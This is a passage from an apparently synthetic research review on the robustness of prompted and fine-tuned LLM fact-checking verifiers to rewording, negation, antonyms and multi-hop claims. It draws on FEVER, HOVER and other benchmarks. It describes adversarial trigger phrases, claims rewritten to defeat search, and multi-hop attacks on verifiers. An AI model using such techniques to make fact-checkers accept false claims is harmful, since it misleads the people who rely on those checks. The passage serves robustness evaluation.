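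Informal language may do more damage at the search stage. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which turning FEVER claims into conversational speech cut the share of relevant pages found by one search method from 90% to 72.2%. FactEval and Wu and colleagues' test would miss this effect because neither includes a search. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) reports that claims deliberately rewritten to disrupt search and reasoning lowered the accuracy of search-enabled systems from 78.7% to 53.7%. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses plain paraphrase and informal style as baselines.

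Rewording may do so little harm partly because the prompt contains the evidence, so the model can compare two texts and need not recall the fact. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests how well models separate true from false statements as the wording becomes less like their training text. The edits include typing errors, punctuation noise and Yoda's inverted word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). The paper concludes that this ability relies on superficial resemblance to familiar text. A verifier that works from memory may therefore be more fragile than FactEval suggests.

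### Rewording the prompt

A prompted verifier can also be sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Fine-tuned verifiers did not have this weakness because they received only the claim and the evidence. Sensitivity to the instructions and sensitivity to the claim need separate tests, because an attacker can usually reword a claim but not the developer's prompt.

*JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether a model used to judge other texts returns the same verdict when the prompt is reworded. It tests 25 models on 880 items in four tasks. To separate the effect of rewording from ordinary randomness, it compares a judge's agreement across reworded prompts with its agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale of answers and by at most 0.057 on the others. When closely related versions of a model were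 not counted as separate evidence, the effect passed the benchmark's threshold for practical importance on two tasks. The benchmark covers judging in general, so the size of the effect may differ for three-way verdicts on claims.

In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt than FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on more than 1,800 tasks. The three models were similarly accurate, though, scoring 91.7%, 92.8% and 93.8% on 1,000 FEVER claims with retrieved evidence and only two possible verdicts.

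FactEval's zero-shot prompt told the model that it was "an intelligent fact checker trained on Wikipedia", but its few-shot prompt did not, so the difference between the two settings reflects the change of instructions as well as the examples. Mamta and Cocarascu also do not report repeated runs on unaltered claims.

### Phrases added to the claim

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein found words that pushed a fine-tuned RoBERTa verifier towards a wrong verdict when placed in front of almost any claim. No published study appears to have tried such words on a prompted verifier, so it is still unclear whether they would have the same effect there.

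There is some reason to doubt that the trigger words would still change a large language model's verdict. The search tailored them to RoBERTa, and many of the strongest were negation words, which can change the correct verdict. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that describes the study, reports 8 negation words among the 18 leading triggers, but only one when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning. The other triggers may exploit patterns that RoBERTa learned from FEVER and that a model without that training would not share.

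The nearest available test is FactEval's appended phrase "and true is true", which was not optimised against any model and adds nothing to the claim's content. Few-shot Llama lost 38.2% of its accuracy, but few-shot Mistral lost only 7.3%. BERT lost 14.6%, but it lost nearly as much on contractions, so the phrase itself had little effect on BERT. Few-shot Llama's accuracy was 22 points lower with the phrase than with contractions.

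Extra words alone do not explain Llama's result. Repeating the first quarter of the claim at its end left few-shot Llama at 58.6%, compared with 41.2% after the tautology. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the tautology interferes with the pattern the model has picked up from the worked examples. This fits zero-shot Llama's smaller loss of 22.1%, which is not much more than the 17.2% it lost on contractions. The word "true" might also make the model more likely to answer Supported, but the study does not break the errors down by verdict. Llama was the only base model tested, so its weakness could come from the lack of instruction training or from something particular to Llama. Testing the instruction-trained version of the same model would separate the two.

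A more direct test may come from softlab-unimore's *FactFlip*, software that searches for trigger words without using gradients. It draws candidates from a list of antonym pairs and ranks them by their effect on a model's output scores. A language model then writes the chosen words into claims, with a check that the claims remain valid. The instructions show how to rank the words separately for fine-tuned RoBERTa and for Qwen2.5-14B, a general model without that fine-tuning, but include no results. The evaluation step takes the model and the file of altered claims as separate inputs, so one could also use the software to test Qwen on claims built around RoBERTa's triggers.

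## Can prompted models handle negation and antonyms?

Misspelling or rewording a claim shouldn't change its verdict, but a negation usually reverses it. The verifier has to notice one short word and work out which part of the claim it applies to. Simple negations lowered the score of the classifier that Thorne and Vlachos tested by 32 percentage points. A drop like this could happen because the verifier treats "not" as a sign that a claim is false, as BERT learned to do from FEVER, or because it ignores the "not".

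### Four kinds of reversal

Suppose the evidence is a report that Brazil beat Italy on penalties in the 1994 World Cup final, after neither side scored in normal or extra time. "Brazil won the final" is Supported and "Italy won the final" is Refuted. The table shows the correct verdict for each changed claim and the answer a verifier with each fault would give.

| Change | Claim | Correct verdict | Verifier that ignores "not" | Verifier that takes "not" as a sign of Refuted |
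|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit negation, true claim | Brazil did not win the final | Refuted | Supported | Refuted |
| Explicit negation, false claim | Italy did not win the final | Supported | Refuted | Refuted |
| Antonym | Brazil lost the final | Refuted | no effect | no effect |
| Double negation | It is not true that Brazil did not win the final | Supported | Supported | Refuted |
| Negation of one part | Brazil won the final, but not in extra time | Supported | Refuted | Refuted |

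A verifier that ignores "not" fails on negated true claims, but one that treats "not" as a sign that the claim is false passes. When a true claim is negated twice, the first verifier passes and the second fails. Both fail on negated false claims, so those errors don't show which fault is responsible. A test should therefore include a mixture of these claims and report the results for each type separately.

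In the last claim, "not" applies only to "in extra time". A verifier that applied it to the whole sentence would wrongly conclude that the claim denies Brazil's victory.

Antonyms contain no "not", so a model's errors on them must have another cause, such as reliance on the words that the claim and evidence share. Antonyms are also not always exact opposites. If a league match ends in a draw, "Brazil won" and "Brazil lost" are both false.

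### The consistency test

A claim and its negation must get opposite verdicts when the evidence is enough to decide between them, and both should get Not Enough Information when it isn't. A tester can apply this rule without knowing which claim is true. For example, a verifier that supports both has made at least one mistake.

A graded version of the rule requires the probability of a true fact to equal one minus the probability of its negation. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes attempts to train models to meet this requirement. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) instead prompts a model for reasons, first assuming that a claim is true and then assuming that it is false, and uses a second model to measure how far the two sets contradict each other. If a model has reliably learned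 that Canberra is Australia's capital, its reasons should name Canberra under either assumption.

The best-known violation of the rule is by Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, which answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and again when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits the example to two different papers in two parts of the survey, and one of them, a fact-checking study by Ghosh and colleagues, doesn't contain it. The example is also weaker evidence than it appears, because "Is an albatross not an organism?" can be a rhetorical question that expects the answer yes, so the two answers may be consistent.

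Passing the test does not make a verifier right, because two wrong verdicts are as consistent as two right ones.

### Consistency on database facts

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) ran the test on a large scale in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, using facts from three knowledge graphs. These are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Thomas Mann, award winner, Nobel Prize in Literature). Each prompt listed related facts from the database, up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and asked whether a given fact was correct. The model could answer only yes or no. The main tests covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2B, with smaller tests on Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o.

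Write V(*q*) = 1 if the model accepts the fact *q* and V(*q*) = 0 if it rejects it. The model is consistent if:

V(not *q*) = 1 − V(*q*)

V(*p* and *q*) = 1 exactly when V(*p*) = 1 and V(*q*) = 1

V(*p* or *q*) = 1 exactly when V(*p*) = 1 or V(*q*) = 1, or both

A model's consistency score is the share of cases in which the relevant rule holds.

For single facts, though, Ghosh and colleagues made the "negations" by replacing the object with a wrong one, without adding "not". For example, the negation of "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam" names Sorkh Qaleh, a place in Iran, as the capital. This measures whether a model can tell a true fact from a false one, which is closer to FEVER's swapped names than to a negation like "did not win". The table gives the consistency scores, in percent, on facts from Freebase, one of the three databases. Where there are two figures, the second is the score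 after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fact and its false counterpart | Two facts joined by "and" | Two facts joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66 → 96 | 70 → 84 | 91 → 90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76 → 94 | 47 → 86 | 83 → 77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81 → 86 | 67 → 83 | 73 → 97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53 | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 95 | 95 |

A little arithmetic shows what the first column adds to ordinary accuracy. Each pair has one true and one false member. If *r* is the share of pairs that the model judges entirely correctly and *w* the share that it judges entirely wrongly, then consistency is *r* + *w*, and accuracy is *r* plus half of the remaining pairs. Solving for *w* gives:

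*w* = (consistency − 2 × accuracy + 1) / 2

Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 87% and a consistency of 76%, so *w*, the share of pairs with both answers wrong, is about 1%. It is also 1% or less for the other Llama models and Gemma. Almost every consistent pair was therefore correct, and on this material the consistency score is little more than accuracy on a stricter scale.

The errors tend toward accepting claims. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, Llama 2 7B accepted both a true claim that a director had won a Golden Globe for a film and the same claim with the wrong film. Their results for facts joined by "and" or "or" suggest that this was common. On NELL, the second database, Llama 2 7B was right on 26% of the "and" statements and 75% of the "or" statements. If the four combinations of true and false facts are equally common, a model that always answers yes will score 25% and 75%.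 Such a model also satisfies the consistency rules for "and" and "or" perfectly and breaks only the rule for negation. This may be why fine-tuning sometimes lowered consistency on "or" statements. Gemma's consistency on those statements in NELL fell from 98% to 87%, while its accuracy rose from 75% to 88%.

The fine-tuning used 4,000 examples from Freebase, split equally among true facts, false facts, "and" statements and "or" statements. Average accuracy across models and datasets rose from 69% to 88%, and average consistency rose from 74% to 88%. Both measures also improved on NELL, which was not in the training data. Fine-tuning for many rounds lowered the models' scores on two general benchmarks, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend stopping early.

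Ghosh and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, telling each model to answer yes if the fact was in the context and no otherwise. Consistency on single facts rose from 53% to 99% for Llama 2 70B and from 91% to 98% for GPT-4o, but fell from 76% to 64% for Llama 2 7B. The larger models could evidently do the task, but the original prompt had not made it clear to them. The instruction also makes the task easier, since it reduces fact-checking to finding a matching line in a list.

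### When the negation is in the words

Three smaller tests by Ghosh and colleagues come closer to real negation. In one, on the scope of negation, a model should give the same verdict on "not (*p* or *q*)" and "not *p* and not *q*" because they are equivalent. Llama 2 13B always did, but only because it answered yes to every statement, and just 25% of its verdicts were correct. After fine-tuning that included some statements of this type, its accuracy was 99%.

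The second test pairs a statement that some entity links two others with a statement that no entity does. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B each had 0% consistency and 50% accuracy, which means they gave the same answer to both statements in every pair. GPT-4o had 78% consistency and 91% accuracy. This was its clearest weakness in the study apart from a test on chains of two facts.

Only the third test uses written claims. Ghosh and colleagues took 800 claims from FEVER (580 Supported, 220 Refuted) and wrote a negation of each by hand. Gemma 2B, without fine-tuning, gave opposite verdicts to a claim and its negation in 95% of cases, so it did not ignore the negation. But its accuracy was only 73%. By the formula above, it misjudged both the claim and its negation in about a quarter of pairs.

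Those two figures are close to what the old shortcut would produce. A verifier that accepted every original claim and rejected every claim with an added negation would be perfectly consistent. It would be right on both members of each pair built from a Supported claim and wrong on both members of each pair built from a Refuted one, so with 580 Supported claims out of 800, its accuracy would be 72.5%.

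The match could be a coincidence. The figures come from a test split of 200 claims, whose mix of labels may differ, and Ghosh and colleagues do not break the errors down by label. The model also had little evidence, because its context consisted of five similar claims instead of passages from Wikipedia. Still, a prompted model with weak evidence may well default to labeling plain statements true and negated ones false. After fine-tuning on 400 of the claims, Gemma's accuracy was 95%.

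### Questions with a "not" in them

Gemma 2B and Llama 2 are old and small by 2026 standards. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, including the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) and Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic), on question answering, not claim verification. They asked a model for the capital of Spain and then, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any answer except Madrid would do, but the models often answered Madrid again.

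The benchmark has 105,048 such pairs, drawn from six existing datasets. Two cover general facts, two, including SynthWorlds, use invented people and places, and two ask about images. The negated questions use "not", "never", "by no means" or a contraction such as "isn't". The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model repeated its original answer, counting only questions it had first answered correctly. These percentages are calculated from the change rates that Yoon and colleagues report.

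| Model | Same answer repeated, average | Same answer repeated, SynthWorlds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 | 57.1 |

The averages cover all six datasets, except those for Llama and OLMo, which cannot process images. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models did not clearly beat the best open one. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city.

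Models more often kept the same answer after negation when they were more confident of the original answer. They may overlook the "not" when they remember a well-known fact, but the high rates on SynthWorlds show that memory cannot be the whole explanation. However, SynthWorlds supplies only 840 of the benchmark's pairs.

GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers were the same. Three of the researchers checked its judgments by labelling 240 examples. On the 102 examples where repetition was in question, Luna agreed with the researchers' majority label 98.0% of the time. Agreement was 97.1% on whether the original answer was correct and 84.6% on whether a changed answer was of the right kind, though the last figure is based on only 39 examples. All the checked answers came from Gemma 3 12B, so the check does not cover how Luna judged its own answers. Even so, an error rate of a few percent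 could not produce repetition rates of 37% to 71%.

The questions are a bigger source of doubt. The same judge had removed 17% of the original pairs as ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning. It agreed with people only 84.6% of the time on whether "not" applied to the whole question, and the people were unanimous in 77.1% of cases. Most of the problems came from "never", because "What is never the capital of Spain?" seems to be about time. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also a strange thing to ask. Some of the repeated answers may come from a model treating "not" as a mistake and answering the question a person more probably meant.

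Yoon and colleagues also looked inside the open models, and their findings suggest that failures on negation are not simply due to the model ignoring the "not". In Gemma 3 12B, negation consistently weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that favour particular alternatives. The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were smaller. In one component, the share of attention going to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

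Training a model on negated questions can introduce a new shortcut. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 86.5% of questions from datasets it had not trained on, up from 46.9%, but it now gave the same few answers to almost everything. When the question ruled out the stock answer, the model changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues designed a training method that demands a larger correction when the model was more confident, and it reached 85.0% without this side effect.

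### Is it the old failure?

Prompted models mostly make the opposite error from the fine-tuned verifiers. BERT gave "did not" too much weight, while the models that Yoon and colleagues tested gave "not" too little. The Llama models in the database tests often accepted both a statement and its opposite, though that looks more like a general tendency to agree than a failure to take "not" into account. Negated false claims would distinguish these explanations, because a model that accepts everything will correctly accept "Italy did not win the final", while a model that ignores "not" will reject it.

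The exception is Gemma 2B, whose results on the FEVER claims resemble what the old shortcut would produce. This is also the only one of these tests that uses written claims, so it would be premature to conclude that the shortcut has disappeared from prompted verifiers. However, Gemma 2B is a single small model, and GPT-4o's 98% on single facts suggests that a capable model makes few mistakes when given a clear instruction and the relevant evidence.

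Recent models still err on negated questions, at rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Yoon and colleagues' main results do not compare answers with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before replying, so it is unclear from those results whether it would help. The error rates probably overstate the danger for fact-checking, because a model answering a negated question has to reject the answer it would otherwise give and find another. To check a negated claim, it compares two sentences and chooses between fixed labels, usually with the evidence provided.

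Researchers have studied antonyms and double negations less. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues tested "lost" in place of "won", and the closest either comes to testing a double negation is the statements about "not (*p* or *q*)". Cheng and colleagues mention antonyms only as a way to generate training data. FactFlip's antonym pairs could supply claims for an antonym test.

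## Does step-by-step reasoning help with claims that combine several facts?

The early verifiers failed on most multi-hop claims, often because the search missed a page they needed. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make prompted verifiers check such claims one fact at a time. This clearly helped weaker models. With stronger ones, the gains are smaller and less consistent, and some step-by-step methods do worse than asking directly for a verdict.

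### One claim, four methods

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. Cameron was, but Christopher Nolan, who directed *Interstellar*, was born in London, so the claim is false. Nolan's name does not appear in the claim, so a verifier has to identify him before it can look up his birthplace. The examples below show how four methods would handle the claim. Only the program in the last example comes from the paper, and the other outputs are illustrations.

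With a direct prompt, the model outputs only "false." The answer is correct, but the output doesn't show whether the model identified Nolan or guessed.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a few sentences of reasoning before its verdict. It might write that Cameron comes from Ontario, that Nolan directed *Interstellar* and that Nolan comes from London, and then conclude that the claim is false. It writes all of this in one pass, and nothing checks the individual steps.

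*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) introduces Hierarchical Step-by-Step (HiSS), a prompting method designed to make the model more thorough. Given the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the model first splits it into one claim about each director. It then writes questions about each part, such as who directed *Interstellar* and, once it has the answer, where Christopher Nolan was born. After each question, it states whether it is confident of the answer. If it isn't, the software sends the question to Google and adds the top result to the prompt. Finally, the model reads everything it has written and chooses a verdict.

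ProgramFC, a method from Pan and colleagues, uses different models for planning and checking. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, writes a short program for each new claim, guided by 20 examples. FLAN-T5 then answers the program's questions and judges its simple statements.

| Step | Function | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | James Cameron was born in Canada | true |
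| 2 | Question | Who directed *Interstellar*? | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify | (answer from step 2) was born in Canada | false |
| 4 | Predict | step 1 and step 3 | false |

The last step is plain logic, so a reader can see exactly which check made the claim fail. The full version of ProgramFC runs five different programs for each claim and takes the majority verdict.

### The results from 2023

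Zhang and Gao tested their method with a GPT-3.5 model on news claims from two fact-checking sites. Chain-of-thought prompting did worse than asking directly, with an F1 score of 44.4% against 48.5% on RAWFC, a set with three possible verdicts. In a sample of 40 errors, the chain of thought left out an important part of the claim in 60% and contained a made-up fact in 43%.

HiSS scored 53.9% on RAWFC, but much of its gain over the direct prompt came from the search engine. Without search, HiSS scored 49.8%, only 1.3 points above the direct prompt. Removing the step that splits claims while keeping the questions lowered the score by 1.5 points, equivalent to about three claims in a test set of 200.

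These news claims aren't sorted by the number of facts they contain, so researchers use HOVER for that. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built this dataset by lengthening simpler claims. One claim was originally that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR series. Writers replaced Carpentier's name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season" and the Ford Fusion with the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives. Each replacement added a hop, which is one more Wikipedia article that the verifier needs. The claim now requires four articles and no longer contains two of the names that would lead to them. HOVER merges Refuted and Not Enough Information into one label because annotators could not reliably tell them apart on such claims.

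Pan and colleagues also used the dataset from *FEVEROUS* (2021), which contains claims whose evidence may be in text or tables. They kept the 2,962 claims that need only sentences as evidence and called this subset FEVEROUS-S. They do not divide it by number of hops. The table gives average F1 scores in percent, first with gold evidence and then with evidence the system had to find. Guessing would score about 50% on HOVER.

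| Verifier | HOVER, 2 hops | HOVER, 3 hops | HOVER, 4 hops | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, direct | 73.7 / 69.0 | 65.7 / 60.2 | 58.1 / 55.4 | 90.8 / 63.7 |
| Codex, direct | 70.6 / 65.1 | 66.5 / 56.6 | 63.5 / 57.3 | 89.8 / 62.6 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 74.1 / 69.4 | 66.1 / 60.6 | 65.7 / 59.2 | 91.8 / 67.8 |
| ProgramFC, five programs | 75.7 / 70.3 | 68.5 / 63.4 | 66.8 / 57.7 | 92.7 / 68.1 |

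With gold evidence, a single program beat FLAN-T5 by half a point or less at two and three hops but by 7.6 points at four. Part of the four-hop gain comes from using Codex, which also beat FLAN-T5 at four hops when it judged the claims directly. A single program beat direct Codex prompting by 2.2 points. The five-program version also benefits from voting, which the direct prompts did not use.

Pan and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting without any evidence, using the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples beat direct prompting by 1.4 points on average. Without examples, telling the model to think step by step lowered the score on two-hop claims from 56.5% to 50.3% and helped only slightly on claims with more hops. All the HOVER scores in this test were close to chance, so they show little more than that these models had not memorised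 the facts.

### Search or reasoning?

Search often misses articles needed to check multi-hop claims. In the HOVER study, Jiang and colleagues kept the top 100 articles from a word-matching search for each claim. These included every article needed for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 16% of four-hop claims. A word-matching search is unlikely to find Carpentier's page if the claim never names him. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) describes the longer claims as fragile chains in which one missed search makes the whole check fail.

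Step-by-step methods have a clear advantage in searching for evidence, because each answer supplies a name for the next search. Pan and colleagues found more of the gold passages on every dataset when they searched with the steps of the program instead of the original claim, with the largest improvement (37.1%) on four-hop claims. But ProgramFC's verdicts on four-hop claims with retrieved evidence were barely better than those of Codex alone (57.7% against 57.3%).

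Comparing scores with gold and retrieved evidence separates search errors from other errors. On FEVEROUS-S, ProgramFC scored 92.7% with gold evidence and 24.6 points lower with retrieved evidence, so search was the main problem. On HOVER, it lost only 5 to 9 points to search, but even with gold evidence it was 24 to 33 points short of a perfect score. Some of that shortfall comes from the dataset, since people given the evidence agreed with HOVER's labels in only 87% to 93% of cases. The loss from search may also look smaller than it is, because a verifier that scores 67% with gold evidence cannot fall far before it is no better than guessing.

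Faulty programs cause some of ProgramFC's remaining errors. Annotators examined 300 claims that it got wrong, 100 for each number of hops. For two-hop claims, 71% of the programs were correct, but FLAN-T5 had answered a step wrongly. For four-hop claims, 77% of the programs were faulty. One claim stated that the ghost town of Emery is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked for another city near Emery and checked whether the two cities were near each other, when it should have checked whether Emery was near the first city.

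Planning also requires a claim whose wording shows the steps. Pan and colleagues give the example "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", which depends on two dates it does not mention. Codex struggled to write correct programs for claims like this.

An older result suggests that four-hop claims are not necessarily harder to verify than two-hop claims when the model is given the evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT on HOVER's 18,171 training claims. With gold evidence, its accuracy was 79.8% at two hops, 83.5% at three and 78.6% at four. Pan and colleagues gave the fine-tuned verifiers in their comparison only 20 examples from the dataset, which is largely why ProgramFC looks so much better. However, BERT scored 63.7% overall when trained on the claims alone, so its results partly reflect shortcuts it learned from HOVER.

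### Newer models

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, repeated the comparison with newer models and gold evidence, and also used EX-FEVER, another set of claims that require two or three linked Wikipedia articles. The table gives average F1 scores in percent. HiSS ran on GPT-4o-mini without web access, while ProgramFC still used Codex and a small FLAN-T5.

| Verifier | HOVER, 2 hops | HOVER, 3 hops | HOVER, 4 hops | EX-FEVER, 2 hops | EX-FEVER, 3 hops |
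|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3, direct | 76.1 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| HiSS | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 74.9 |
| ProgramFC | 76.3 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 86.7 | 80.6 |

The multi-hop attack therefore still works when the evidence is supplied, though less well. Every verifier in the table scored lower on four-hop claims than on two-hop ones, by 8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 16 for Qwen3. Not all of the drop is due to the extra hops, because four-hop claims are also longer and contain more words to misread. These results test the original attack only indirectly, since no published study seems to have run Hidey and colleagues' own claims through a prompted verifier. None of these methods matched the 2020 BERT on four-hop claims. BERT's figure is accuracy instead of F1, but the two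 are close on a set with nearly equal numbers of each label. BERT may have done better partly because it learned from thousands of examples what HOVER's annotators counted as supported.

Whether splitting claims helps depends on the dataset. HiSS scored lower than a direct verdict from the same model at every length on HOVER, by as much as 8 points, but scored 2 to 3 points higher on EX-FEVER. ProgramFC also did well on EX-FEVER, although its checking model had only 3 billion parameters.

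ReflectFact also splits claims, but it has the model re-examine each step before going on. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a claim that gave the wrong year, 2017, for the film *War Dogs*. One step of an earlier method replaced the description "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title, which removed the error that the verifier was supposed to catch. Without the re-examination, ReflectFact's score on four-hop claims fell from 73.7% to 70.0%, not much above the score for a direct verdict. In a sample of 40 of ReflectFact's remaining errors, hallucinated facts were still the most common cause, even though the correct evidence was in the prompt.

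Methods that don't split the claim can do just as well. Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, search for each name in the claim, condense the results into a paragraph and ask a model for one verdict on the whole claim. If the model reports low confidence, they ask it to check its reasoning. With retrieved evidence, this method scored 64.0% on three-hop claims, 61.0% on four-hop claims and 72.6% on FEVEROUS-S, ahead of ProgramFC and three other step-by-step methods run on the same model. Sun and colleagues credit the gains to avoiding the noise that splitting creates, but their ablation suggests the gains came from the low-confidence check. Using Qwen3-32B, they compared their method with BiDeV, which splits claims and assigns the work to several model roles. Without the check, their method scored lower than BiDeV on two-hop claims, three-hop claims and FEVEROUS-S, and about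 the same on four-hop claims.

There is less evidence on models that reason at length before answering, and no one seems to have published HOVER scores by number of hops for models such as DeepSeek-R1. In the closest study, *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B write out its evidence and intermediate conclusions for EX-FEVER claims, and counted these steps. Accuracy rose with the length of the chain up to a point and then fell quickly. They took this as a sign that long chains introduce noise, and trained a model with rewards for correct answers, for chains of moderate length and for using more evidence than intermediate conclusions. But a model may also write more when a claim is hard, so the difficulty of the claims could explain both the long chains and the lower accuracy.

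*Think Right, Not More* (2025) studied giving models more computation when checking claims about numbers, for example by generating several lines of reasoning and choosing the best one. Adding sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some of them concerned side issues and drew the reasoning away from the central fact. The sub-questions were also redundant because the lines of reasoning already covered different aspects of the claim. Similarly, in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts hardly changed GPT-4's results but made checking two to four times as expensive.

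### How errors add up

Even if the split is perfect, checking the parts separately has a cost. Suppose a claim has *n* parts and the verifier judges each correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It accepts the claim only if it accepts every part, which is the rule in MiniCheck. To accept a true claim, it must be right about all *n* parts:

P(accept a true claim) = *pⁿ*

Now suppose one part is false. The verifier will wrongly accept the claim only if it misjudges that part, with probability 1 − *p*, and judges the other *n* − 1 parts correctly. So:

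P(reject a claim with one false part) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*pⁿ*⁻¹

The table shows both probabilities, in percent.

| Parts | True claim accepted, *p* = 0.95 | False claim rejected, *p* = 0.95 | True claim accepted, *p* = 0.80 | False claim rejected, *p* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 64.0 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 87.2 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 95.7 | 41.0 | 89.8 |
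| 5 | 77.4 | 95.9 | 32.8 | 91.8 |

With five parts and *p* = 0.95, the verifier accepts 77% of true claims and rejects 96% of false ones. Its verdicts on whole claims lean towards Refuted, even though it has no bias on the individual parts. Any mistake makes it reject a true claim, but it accepts a false claim only if its sole mistake is on the false part. To accept 90% of true five-part claims, it would need to judge each part correctly 97.9% of the time.

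Splitting a claim into parts can still help, because a single fact is usually easier to judge than a whole claim. If half the claims are true, half have one false part, and each of *n* parts is judged correctly with independent probability *p*, the expected share of correct verdicts is (1 + 2*pⁿ* − *pⁿ*⁻¹)/2. For five parts, this is 86.7% at *p* = 0.95 and 62.3% at *p* = 0.80. At *p* = 0.95, splitting therefore helps if a direct verdict would be right less than about 87% of the time. Splitting lowers accuracy if the parts are hardly easier to judge than the whole claim.

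The independence assumption is often wrong. In the *Interstellar* claim, the check on the director's birthplace depends on getting the director right. A verifier that names the wrong director will check the wrong person's birthplace, though its verdict may still be right by luck if that person wasn't born in Canada either. A missing page can also affect several parts at once. When errors occur together, a verifier accepts true claims more often than *pⁿ* would imply. In the extreme case, where it gets either every part right or every part wrong, it accepts true claims with probability *p* however many parts there are.

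The assumption that true and false parts are equally easy to judge can also fail, which may reverse the bias. Some of the Llama models that Ghosh and colleagues tested tended to accept any statement they were given. A verifier that accepts every true part will still accept every true claim after it is split, but if it also accepts one false part in five, it will accept one in five of the claims with one false part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a related error, in which one part still contained several facts after the split and the model accepted that part on partial evidence.

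When a claim is split into parts, the parts can all be true even though the claim is false. Jiang and colleagues discuss the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film directed by an American. A careless split produces "Bale starred in a 2010 film" and "An American directed a 2010 film". Both could be true even if no American directed a 2010 film starring Bale. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. Long texts written by language models cause further problems for splitting.

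The HOVER comparisons report scores averaged over the two labels, so they can't show whether splitting claims made verifiers favour Refuted, as predicted. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. That would explain many of the mixed results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no consistent benefit across verifiers of different strength or inputs of different length.

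### Splitting the search but not the verdict

A verifier can also split a claim to find evidence and then judge the claim as a whole, so errors from judging each part don't multiply. *SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for adversarial claims, which people wrote to be hard to check. It searches for each part of a claim, has a language model rewrite the part using what the search found, and searches again. The model then picks the best passages from all the searches and judges the original claim. For example, one claim calls *Sons and Lovers* its author's third novel without naming the author. The model added the name D. H. Lawrence, and the second search found a passage describing his third published novel.

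The verifier has to judge the original wording because the rewriting prompt tells the model to correct factual errors. If the verifier judged the rewritten claim, it might approve a false claim that the model had made true. AtomEval found the same problem in rewrites meant as attacks, but here the corrections affect only the search.

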